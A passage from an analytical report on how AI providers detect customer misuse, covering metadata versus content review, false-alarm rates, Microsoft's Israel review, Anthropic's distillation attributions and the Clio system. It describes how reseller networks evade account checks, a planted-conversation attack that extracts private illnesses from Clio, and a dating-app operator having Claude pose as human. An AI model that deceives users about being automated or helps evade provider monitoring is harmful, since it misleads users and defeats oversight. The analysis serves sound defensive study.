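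The more general a service is, the less its provider can learn from metadata about what customers do with it. Request counts are therefore more informative for face matching than for most of what providers now sell. Every call to a face-matching service matches a face, so counting the calls at least counts the act that people worry about. A call to a large language model may ask for a poem, a contract or malware, and the count doesn't show which.

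In some kinds of misuse, the usage pattern makes up much more of the offence than in others. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for their own models. Training one model on another's answers, called distillation, is common and lawful when a developer does it with its own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid it here.

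Anthropic's example prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might send something similar. Anthropic says the misuse was apparent because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Identifying this misuse from usage patterns takes little inference because the misuse consists of collecting answers in bulk.

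Anthropic used network addresses and request metadata to work out who was behind the accounts, but it judged the traffic abnormal partly from the focus and structure of the prompts. Evidence of copying also does not establish downstream harm. Anthropic argues that copied models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but that is a separate claim, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

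### Expected harm is more than volume

Downstream risk can be written as a sum. Sort a customer's use into kinds, such as honest advice about deposits and fake letters from landlords. For each kind, let *n* be the number of uses, *p* the probability that one use leads to harm, and *s* the severity of that harm. Then:

Expected harm = (n₁ × p₁ × s₁) + (n₂ × p₂ × s₂) + …

A provider can learn roughly the total of the *n*s from metadata, but not how that total divides between honest advice and fake letters. The number of requests is also an imperfect count of uses, because one fake letter may take twenty drafts and an AI agent may send hundreds of requests to complete a single task.

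A provider can't calculate the other two terms, the probability and severity of harm, from a bill. The probability depends on what the model can do, what the end user wants and what could prevent the harm. The severity depends on who gets hurt and how badly. A provider can estimate both from its knowledge of the model and the customer, or by examining content.

Suppose customers A and B could cause equally severe harm. A sends 100 million requests, and one in a million leads to serious harm, so the expected number of cases is 100. B sends 1,000 requests, and 5% lead to serious harm, so the expected number is 50. A is therefore expected to cause twice as much harm, even though a single request from B is 50,000 times as likely to cause it. Anyone who read a sample of both customers' traffic would immediately pick out B, but 1,000 randomly chosen requests from A would almost certainly include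 nothing harmful.

A provider that watches only its biggest customers could miss more harmful ones. If A's rate of harm were one in ten million, the expected number of cases would fall to 10 and B would be the more harmful of the two, but A's bill would be the same. B would also be the more harmful if its harms were three times as severe. To rank these customers, the provider needs to know A's rate of harm to within a factor of two, and the number of requests doesn't help estimate that rate.

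The provider also can't decide what to do from the ranking alone. Closing B's account would prevent up to 50 cases and block 950 harmless requests. Closing A's would prevent up to 100 cases but block more than 99.9 million harmless requests. A better filter for A, or a requirement that A check its own end users, would make more sense.

### Most alarms would be false

Metadata can improve an estimate of *p* if customers with a certain usage pattern have caused harm more often than others. The size of the improvement depends on how often harmless customers show the same pattern and how rare harmful customers are.

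A hypothetical provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 10 are harmful. Its detector flags 98.9% of the harmful customers (its recall) and wrongly flags 3.06% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). These rates come from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier for spotting training runs and are used here only as an illustration. Detecting harm would be harder, because training leaves physical traces on a chip and harm does not.

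| | Customers | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 10 | about 10 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | about 306 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 316 |

Only about 3% of the detector's alarms are correct. It classifies about 97% of all customers correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would do so for 99.9% of them.

The alarm is still useful because it raises the chance that a flagged customer is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 32. Staff can review 316 accounts instead of 10,000 and still see nearly all the harmful ones. An alarm is therefore a fair reason to ask a customer some questions, but a poor reason to close its account.

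For half of the alarms to be right at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Adding a second test with the original error rates would achieve about the same, but only if it made its mistakes about different customers. A second test on the same metadata would probably repeat many of the first test's mistakes, since a customer with odd but innocent habits would look odd both times. The second test needs another kind of evidence, such as the customer's explanation, an identity check, or content. Microsoft's scoring of Azure customers already draws on content.

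The result also depends heavily on the number of harmful customers, which a provider doesn't know. If 100 of the 10,000 customers were harmful rather than 10, about a quarter of the alarms would be right. But the error rates could easily be worse. The Alan Turing Institute says false-positive rates in anomaly detection are often 20% to 40%. If that means the share of harmless customers flagged, even a 20% rate would give this provider about 2,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 200 would be right.

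Innocent customers therefore need a way to clear themselves. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August 2026 that OpenAI had given few details of how its Private Safety Processing would handle false positives. An appeal may work when an alert is about particular conversations, because the customer can look them up, but an alert about unusual timing or volume gives the customer much less to respond to.

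### What online platforms detect without reading content

Messaging services and social networks have dealt with this problem for longer than AI providers, and some of them cannot read users' messages. For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed such services about how they detect abuse. She sent the survey to 58 people connected with more than 50 organisations between April and June 2021, and analysed answers from 13 people at 11 of them. The services ranged from WhatsApp, with about 2 billion users, to a link-sharing site with about 2,000.

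Her term "content-oblivious" covers methods in which the provider doesn't itself search users' content. These include metadata analysis and user reports. A report often shows the provider the offending message, but it still counts as content-oblivious because a user chose to share it. All 13 respondents said their services used reports of some kind, while nine used automated scanning of content and nine used metadata. All the services that used metadata looked at network addresses, account names and how often accounts took actions such as sending messages.

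The table shows how many of those nine used metadata against each type of abuse. The other columns show which method respondents considered most useful; some of the 13 did not choose one.

| Type of abuse | Use metadata (of 9) | Scanning most useful | Metadata most useful | User reports most useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots and inauthentic behaviour | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
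| Phishing and malware | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Child sexual abuse images | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation, such as grooming | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Harassment and threats | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| False information | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Adult pornography | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Copyright and similar infringement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

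Metadata worked best against spam and bots, where much of the offence is sending too much or behaving like a machine. It worked worst against abuse that depends on the meaning of words, such as hate speech. Scanning was clearly the best method only for child sexual abuse images, which software can often recognise by comparing files with a database of known ones. Reports ranked first or joint first for everything else.

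These opinions about usefulness don't show how much abuse each method caught. Pfefferkorn did not define "most useful" in the survey, and she recruited largely through professional contacts. The count of eight services that use metadata against child abuse images may be too high, because two respondents, when asked about metadata, described matching image files against known ones, which most people would call scanning.

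Several services used metadata to decide what human reviewers should look at. A former Yahoo employee described how this worked on Yahoo Groups, a discussion group service that has since closed. Once staff had confirmed that a group was sharing child abuse images, they checked which other groups its members belonged to and recommended some of those groups for moderators to review. The abusive groups' usage patterns also differed from those of adult pornography groups. The metadata were useful because someone had already confirmed a case by other means.

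AI providers could copy that method fairly easily. They can look for accounts that share a payment method, network address or pattern of active hours with an account they have already caught, although they don't have lists of friends or group members. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing among the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek.

Usage patterns are less useful for detecting harm on a model API than for detecting bots on a social network, because software sends nearly all API requests. A social network account that posts a thousand times an hour is suspicious, but an API customer that sends a thousand requests an hour may just have a popular product.

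User reports are the biggest loss. Someone who receives a threat on WhatsApp can report it from their own account, but someone who receives a fake letter from a landlord usually has no relationship with the company whose model wrote it, and may not know that a model was involved. The fraudster who asked for the letter won't report it. The firm behind the tenants' chatbot could collect complaints from its own users and pass them on, but users would complain only if they had seen something wrong.

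Reports are also noisy. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, only about 10% of the reports were "actionable", according to figures Pfefferkorn cites. Still, ten of the 13 respondents accepted reports from outside sources such as police, researchers and charities. AI providers can do the same, and people outside may be the only ones who see harm that happens after an answer has left the provider's systems.

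## What have investigations of real customers shown?

Providers rarely publish what they learn about particular customers, but two investigations have been publicly documented at length. Microsoft investigated Israel's Ministry of Defense, a customer it knew well, without opening the ministry's files. Anthropic examined both prompts and metadata when it investigated thousands of accounts whose real users were hiding their identities.

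### Microsoft and Israel's Ministry of Defense

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, according to a later SecurityWeek article. Almost any army at war would use more computing, so the increase by itself was weak evidence of harm.

In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that militaries typically use their own or defence suppliers' software for surveillance, and that it had not provided the ministry with such software. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, called the statement a PR stunt and demanded the full report of the investigation, according to Fortune. Without that report, nobody outside the company could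 judge whether the reviewers had examined the relevant evidence.

On August 6, the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published much more specific allegations. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in the company and in Israeli military intelligence, according to TRT World's *Israel uses Microsoft to store “a million calls an hour”*. They reported that the unit had used a separate area of Azure since 2022, and three sources from the unit said the system had helped prepare airstrikes. Microsoft denied knowing that the unit was storing call data.

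According to the investigation, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Azure servers in the Netherlands and Ireland by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. That comparison assumes that all of the data was audio, at roughly 58 megabytes an hour. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* notes that it was unclear whether all of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The same amount of drone video or office backups could have led to the same storage bill.

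Microsoft opened its second review on August 15. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which an outside technical firm assisted. The investigators used Microsoft's own business records: financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither Microsoft nor the outside firms opened the ministry's content, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

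### What the business records established

On September 25, six weeks into the review, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report. The evidence included information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services.

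These records could show who the customer was, how much it stored and in which country, and which kinds of service it used, but not that the files were phone calls, unless an employee had mentioned it in an email or document. The AP's story, as SecurityWeek carried it, went further than Smith and reported that the review had found Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance.

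Microsoft worked around part of this problem by giving the ministry's representatives an opportunity to show that their use of the disabled services complied with its terms. Microsoft doesn't report what they answered. A provider that has promised not to read files can still ask a customer to show compliance. A refusal to answer is some evidence of noncompliance, although a military may have other reasons for secrecy.

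If Unit 8200 had been on Azure since 2022, Microsoft presumably already had billing records for its storage during the first review, which found nothing. But that review responded to employees and the public, who had asked whether Microsoft's technology was harming people in Gaza, and billing records can't show that. The second review responded to the *Guardian*, which had alleged that a specific unit was keeping a certain kind of data in a certain country, so investigators could check parts of the allegation against the records. The records supported the *Guardian*'s report, but there is no sign that they had led anyone at Microsoft to suspect a problem before it.

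Smith thanked the *Guardian* and explained that its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. This explanation is accurate but incomplete, because some of the reporters' sources were inside Microsoft. According to their investigation, Microsoft employees had worked with the military on the system's security, daily by some accounts. Some employees had also raised ethical concerns, and sources alleged that the company ignored or reassigned those employees. If these accounts are right, Microsoft's own staff knew some of what headquarters did not, and headquarters could have asked them without breaking its promises about customer content.

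Later events fit this explanation. In May 2026 the Israeli newspaper *Globes* reported that the head of Microsoft Israel was leaving after an internal investigation. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had examined whether the Israeli office was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. According to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*, Microsoft declined to comment on the reported investigation and referred *Globes* to its earlier announcement of the departure.

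### What happened after the cut-off

An Israeli security official told the AP that Microsoft's decision would not damage the military's operational capabilities. Microsoft would not tell the AP how it would stop the surveillance from being moved to any of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, or confirm that the affected unit was Unit 8200, according to the AP story in the Manila Bulletin (2025).

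Unit 8200 may not have needed another subscription. The *Guardian* later reported that the data appeared to have left the country where Microsoft stored it, and that the unit had planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's final summary mentions reports of a planned move to a competing cloud. According to JNS, *Globes* reported in 2026 that some of Israel's defence systems had moved to Amazon and Google. That report does not specify whether the phone recordings were moved too.

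Microsoft therefore ended some of its involvement, but there is no public evidence that this reduced the surveillance. If the data moved to another provider, Microsoft can no longer see even how much there is. The new provider would see a large government customer uploading a lot of data, but would not have the records that Microsoft's investigators used.

Closing the subscriptions may also have had an unintended consequence. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating a US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the October 7 attacks. The defendant had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings prosecutors were using as evidence. A provider that disables a service based on its billing records may not know what else the customer uses it to store.

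Microsoft had disabled the services connected with one set of allegations, but its other work for the ministry continued. Human rights groups thought this was too little. On October 10, Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International, Access Now and others published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies, and calling for further investigation.

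Covington completed its work without changing its findings, and Microsoft released the final summary on June 4, 2026. It announced follow-up measures in five areas:

- more thorough review of national security work before signing a contract
- closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US
- periodic review of its rules and how they apply, for instance when a project changes or a war begins
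- clearer guidance to employees on acceptable use and on when to pass a question upwards
- a new channel, anonymous if the employee wishes, for reporting concerns about how customers use its technology

With these measures, Microsoft is mainly trying to learn more about customers before it signs contracts with them and to hear sooner from employees who have relevant information. That seems a sensible response to this case. None of the measures adds routine monitoring of storage or usage records. The one on clearances may matter most, because an employee with a foreign clearance could know what a military customer is doing and be legally unable to tell headquarters. Microsoft doesn't say whether that happened in Israel.

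Critics were not satisfied with the investigation. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the data and that the summary left out the departures at Microsoft Israel. HG (2026) reported in *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft 'sham' investigation* that No Azure for Apartheid called the investigation a sham. The method could not resolve the objection about contents, because Microsoft could not find out what the recordings contained without breaking its privacy promise. The summary gives no sign that Microsoft considered a compromise, such as an inspection by someone both sides trusted.

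### How Anthropic identified copying campaigns

Anthropic seems to have discovered the copying campaigns that it attributed in February 2026 to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by noticing unusual prompts in its own traffic. It then relied mainly on metadata to work out which accounts belonged together and who was behind them.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites for the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
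| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and technical infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same behavior from the same users on their platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it did not publish the underlying records.

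Traffic volume was a poor guide to who was behind it. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the traffic, yet Anthropic traced that share to individual researchers. Across the three campaigns, the roughly 24,000 accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each. An AI agent could use that many on a few tasks, so many of the accounts would have looked unremarkable individually.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A provider could see such a shift in its request logs without reading a prompt, but many honest customers also switch to a new model on release day. The switch was informative because Anthropic had already linked the accounts and knew what they were asking for.

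The prompts were the main evidence of purpose. Some of the DeepSeek prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is useful training material. Others asked for harmless rewordings of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks these were probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Payment records and timing could have shown that one organisation controlled a group of accounts, but an ordinary business with disorganised purchasing might also have several accounts.

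### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large numbers of accounts and pass requests through them. The resellers, which users call "transfer stations", open accounts with false identities, disposable email addresses and stolen or virtual payment cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers. They spread the traffic over Anthropic's own API and the clouds that also sell Claude, and they replace accounts that Anthropic bans.

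One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A shared card or address can therefore show that one reseller operates a group of accounts without showing who sent the requests. For example, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that some of the accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

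By then Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave numbers for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
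| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

On its busiest day, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges, or up to about 860 per account, which is heavy use but perhaps not extraordinary for a programmer with several AI agents. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 exchanges a day. A per-account request limit low enough to stop Xiaomi's accounts would also stop most people who use Claude for work.

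Moonshot's traffic was even harder to distinguish from honest use because much of it came from real users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, which would be fewer than six a day per account if spread evenly over the 5,380 accounts. The questions were as varied as those of any other group of users because the people asking them thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi.

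The investigation also let Anthropic see what other companies' end users were doing. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably connected with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance camera data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. An engineer revealed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Anthropic could describe these users only because it could read the content. In its request records, they would have appeared as small accounts, mostly in Singapore and Japan.

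SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from apps and resellers that recorded their users' conversations with Claude. A provider can't find such a buyer in its own logs, because other people sent the requests, possibly for ordinary reasons. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

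Anthropic now uses metadata to find accounts in reseller networks. It tries to connect a network with an organisation before it acts, so that it can ban more than one account at a time. It can also require a suspicious user to verify their identity. But after it banned a group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

Judging by the published numbers, these campaigns are hard to stop or even measure. In June Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). The September figure for May to July is at least 122 million higher. If all of those extra exchanges came after June 5, the operators averaged more than 2 million a day for eight weeks after Anthropic identified the campaign.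 If many came earlier, Anthropic missed most of the traffic in its first count.

### Replies to the accusations

Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Chinese government had responded in July to a US government accusation that Moonshot used Anthropic's technology to build its Kimi K3 model, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked any evidence and that many US companies had trained on the outputs of Chinese models, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

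The ministry also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for copying to explain them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, about five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. MiniMax's switch within a day shows that a company can start collecting answers from a new model almost immediately. But five weeks is a short time to train on them, so answers from Fable 5 probably could have affected only the last stages of Kimi K3's training. Answers from earlier Claude models could have been used at any stage.

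Independent researchers also had doubts. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that several pointed to the lack of published evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. After Anthropic's first accusations in February, Fortune (2026) had asked where copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Metadata can help show that a company used false accounts to get answers it was not allowed to have, but it can't show how much those answers improved the company's model, so it can't settle Fortune's question.

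In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusations with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. This support is useful but not fully independent, because Anthropic had been sharing its technical evidence with the authorities. The accounts also differ in places. The agencies state that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic says the vast majority of Moonshot's relayed traffic went to Opus, an older family of Claude models.

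The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for three patterns in particular: subscriptions with unusually high use for their price, new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, and single accounts with as much traffic as a large business. A provider can check for all three without reading content. These checks would catch a careless copier, but not the Moonshot accounts with six requests a day. For campaigns spread over many companies, the agencies recommend that model developers, clouds and resellers compare their records.

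They also suggest subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. This would be risky if the suspicion were based only on usage patterns. An honest customer with unusual usage would get worse answers without knowing it, and so would have no reason to appeal.

Anthropic argues that copying does harm beyond its own lost business. It says its research found that a copied model can help with dangerous biological or hacking work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, but its September report gives no figures for this finding. If the finding is right, a provider could not tell from a copying campaign's prompts or metadata what kind of harm might follow.

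### Misuse that started from other clues

In another case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole an API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Comparing the activity with the customer's past usage might have helped, but a know-your-customer check would not have, because the account belonged to a legitimate customer.

In another inquiry, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. The users' affiliation narrowed the search considerably, but Anthropic still had to look at the work to tell which efforts could have harmful uses. It says that users with such affiliations routinely bypass its controls, including by abusing zero data retention,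 but gives no numbers.

Reading the content may not be enough either. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. The studio instructed Claude never to admit that the characters were automated, but such instructions are also common in role-play apps. Anthropic concluded that the deception and the way the studio made money from it were not visible in any individual exchange.

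The studio had obtained its access through reseller networks, and Anthropic says it often shuts down such accounts through its general checks for account abuse. Those checks can detect that a customer is hiding its identity or location, but not what the customer is doing. To recognise the fraud, someone had to compare the conversations with the apps' advertising and find that three in four profiles were run by Claude.

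## Can software turn private content into risk statistics that nobody reads?

Providers can take a middle course between reading customers' conversations and relying on metadata. Software inspects the content, and people see only totals, such as how many requests last week looked like attempts at fraud.

Most customers' terms don't rule out turning content into risk statistics, since providers generally scan requests even under zero data retention (ZDR). A classifier could label a ZDR customer's requests and keep a running count of the labels without storing any text, at least where the terms treat such labels as metadata, as OpenAI's do. But analysing conversations afterwards requires the provider to have kept them. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with ZDR agreements from Clio, its system for this kind of analysis.

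### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic studies what people do with Claude, including uses that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. It has five main steps:

1. A small language model goes through each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, for instance what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details. Ordinary code fills in simpler attributes, such as the number of messages.
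2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm called k-means uses the lists to sort the conversations into groups, often thousands of them.
3. A larger model takes sample answers from each group, and some from neighbouring groups for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Its instructions also forbid private details.
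4. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A further model rates each description for privacy from 1 (could identify a person or a small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes those that fall short. A rating of 3, which is acceptable, means that the description might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

If the tenants' chatbot ran on Claude, Clio might summarize a tenant's long message about a named landlord and a missing deposit as "the user asked how to recover a rental deposit". It would group this with similar questions from other customers' users under a title such as "Advise on disputes between tenants and landlords". An analyst would see the group's title, description and number of conversations.

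The researchers estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, a provider could probably afford to analyse most of its traffic this way.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio against known answers, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 ordinary topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a second test, with 19,488 conversations on 18 harmful topics such as making illegal drugs, it put 84% under the right topic. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlapping topics and to Claude's reluctance to write realistic examples.

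The 84% measures how well Clio distinguishes harmful topics from one another, not harmful conversations from harmless ones. In a separate test of the latter, people and Claude each rated how concerning 200 real conversations were. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. But Anthropic's safety software had already flagged half of these conversations, so harm was far more common among them than in ordinary traffic.

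In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, an automated rater found details that could identify a person or a small group in about 10% of the conversations and about 1.5% of their short summaries. It gave almost all the final group descriptions a privacy rating of 5 and none a rating below 4. The rater was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples with known answers.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and tried to defeat its protections, which nobody was trying to do in that test. They mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 public ones and planted further conversations designed to draw out a particular patient's illness. An attacker who knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom could learn the illness in up to 65% of cases, depending on the models in the copy, compared with 22% by guessing from the same facts. The automated privacy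 check flagged none of the 163 group descriptions that revealed an illness.

The attack worked less well on larger samples. With Claude models and 100,000 chats, it exposed 2% of the patients, even though the attacker knew five symptoms of each. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but thinks the effort would far outweigh the reward, because the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic, and the attacker wouldn't know the sample's dates in advance. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users already send Claude millions of conversations, as the copying campaigns did. Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for a small random sample of everyone's traffic. It would be weaker if a provider used Clio to monitor risk, because the provider would probably analyse much more of the traffic, on a regular schedule.

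### A separate version for catching abuse

The privacy protections also hinder enforcement. If one firm's end users were writing fake letters from landlords, all of their conversations would come from that firm's account, and Clio would discard that group of conversations because it came from too few accounts.

Anthropic therefore runs a different version for safety work. It leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. Its results can be linked to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff can see them. It covers some first-party API traffic, meaning requests customers send directly to Anthropic rather than through a cloud company.

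In one case it grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. It also helped expose unauthorised resellers. In these cases authorised staff reviewed the suspicious groups and could read flagged conversations. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a group alone. Investigators used the statistics to decide where to look, then had to read some of the content.

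Statistics about groups of conversations can help a provider fix its safety classifiers without revealing whose conversations exposed the faults. Anthropic compared how often its classifiers flagged each group with Claude's rating of how concerning the group was. The classifiers flagged only 31% of a group of unrestricted role-play conversations on sensitive themes, and they often wrongly flagged conversations about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

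Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot detect an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it finds only patterns across many conversations. For the rarest and worst harms, a provider still needs a classifier that reacts to individual requests.

### What providers have published

Anthropic's 2024 paper included no results from business customers. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) applied similar methods to first-party API traffic, matching transcripts with a US list of occupational tasks. About 44% of transcripts matched computer and mathematical work, and roughly 10% matched office and administrative work. The 15 largest groups made up about half of the traffic, and around 5% was for developing and evaluating AI systems.

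This is far more than could be learned from request counts or power readings, but the categories describe tasks, so honest and fraudulent letters fall into the same category.

Anthropic has repeated the exercise with data from November 2025 and February 2026. In June 2026 it also linked survey answers to usage data. Surveys can cover effects that happen after a conversation ends, but people who use Claude for fraud are unlikely to report it.

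Annamalai and colleagues outline similar methods that OpenAI and Google used in published studies. For its 2025 study of ChatGPT, OpenAI removed personal details with software, ran the conversations through five classifiers with up to 333 fixed labels each, and published only results that combined data from 100 users. Google's ATLAS (2026), which maps how people use Gemini in the economy, also removes personal details before software summarises conversations and assigns categories.

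Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies in which outside researchers asked the questions. The researchers came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, none of them from API, Team or Enterprise customers. The researchers saw only totals and the groups into which conversations were sorted. The Stanford researchers found that people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. Anthropic passes any groups that reveal misuse to its safety team. It also published most of them, but held back those that described how users got round its safeguards.

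In a two-week audit, a laboratory at Imperial College London failed to identify any user from the results Anthropic published. The auditors did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. They worked only from the published results, so they did not test planted conversations.

The pilot also showed that the groups can be misleading. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions tend to reflect the worst interpretation of a conversation, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic strongly advises against using the groups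 to measure how often a harm occurs, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

### How classifier errors distort a count

A fixed classifier gives figures that a provider can compare from month to month, but its errors can easily outweigh the harm it is counting. Suppose a customer sends a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

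| What happens | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Total the provider sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% of requests are harmful | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Harm doubles to 0.2% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 |
| Harm stays at 0.1%, false-positive rate rises to 1.1% | 900 | 10,989 | 11,889 |

If harm doubles, the total rises by only 8%. A slight increase in the false-positive rate would have about the same effect, and could happen if the customer launched a product for crime novelists. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged requests to tell the two apart, which the arrangement is meant to avoid. The customer could check the sample, but a dishonest customer would have an incentive to call the flags false. Errors were also hard to catch in Anthropic's research pilot because nobody could read the conversations.

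### Differential privacy

Exact totals can reveal private facts even when the provider hides small groups. Anthropic gives the example of a published table covering 100 conversations, with 70% rated as low frustration and 29% as medium. The table omits the "high" category because it has too few users, but a reader can infer that the one remaining conversation was rated high.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to results. It guarantees that a result would have been nearly as likely if any one record had been missing. The definition that Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use is:

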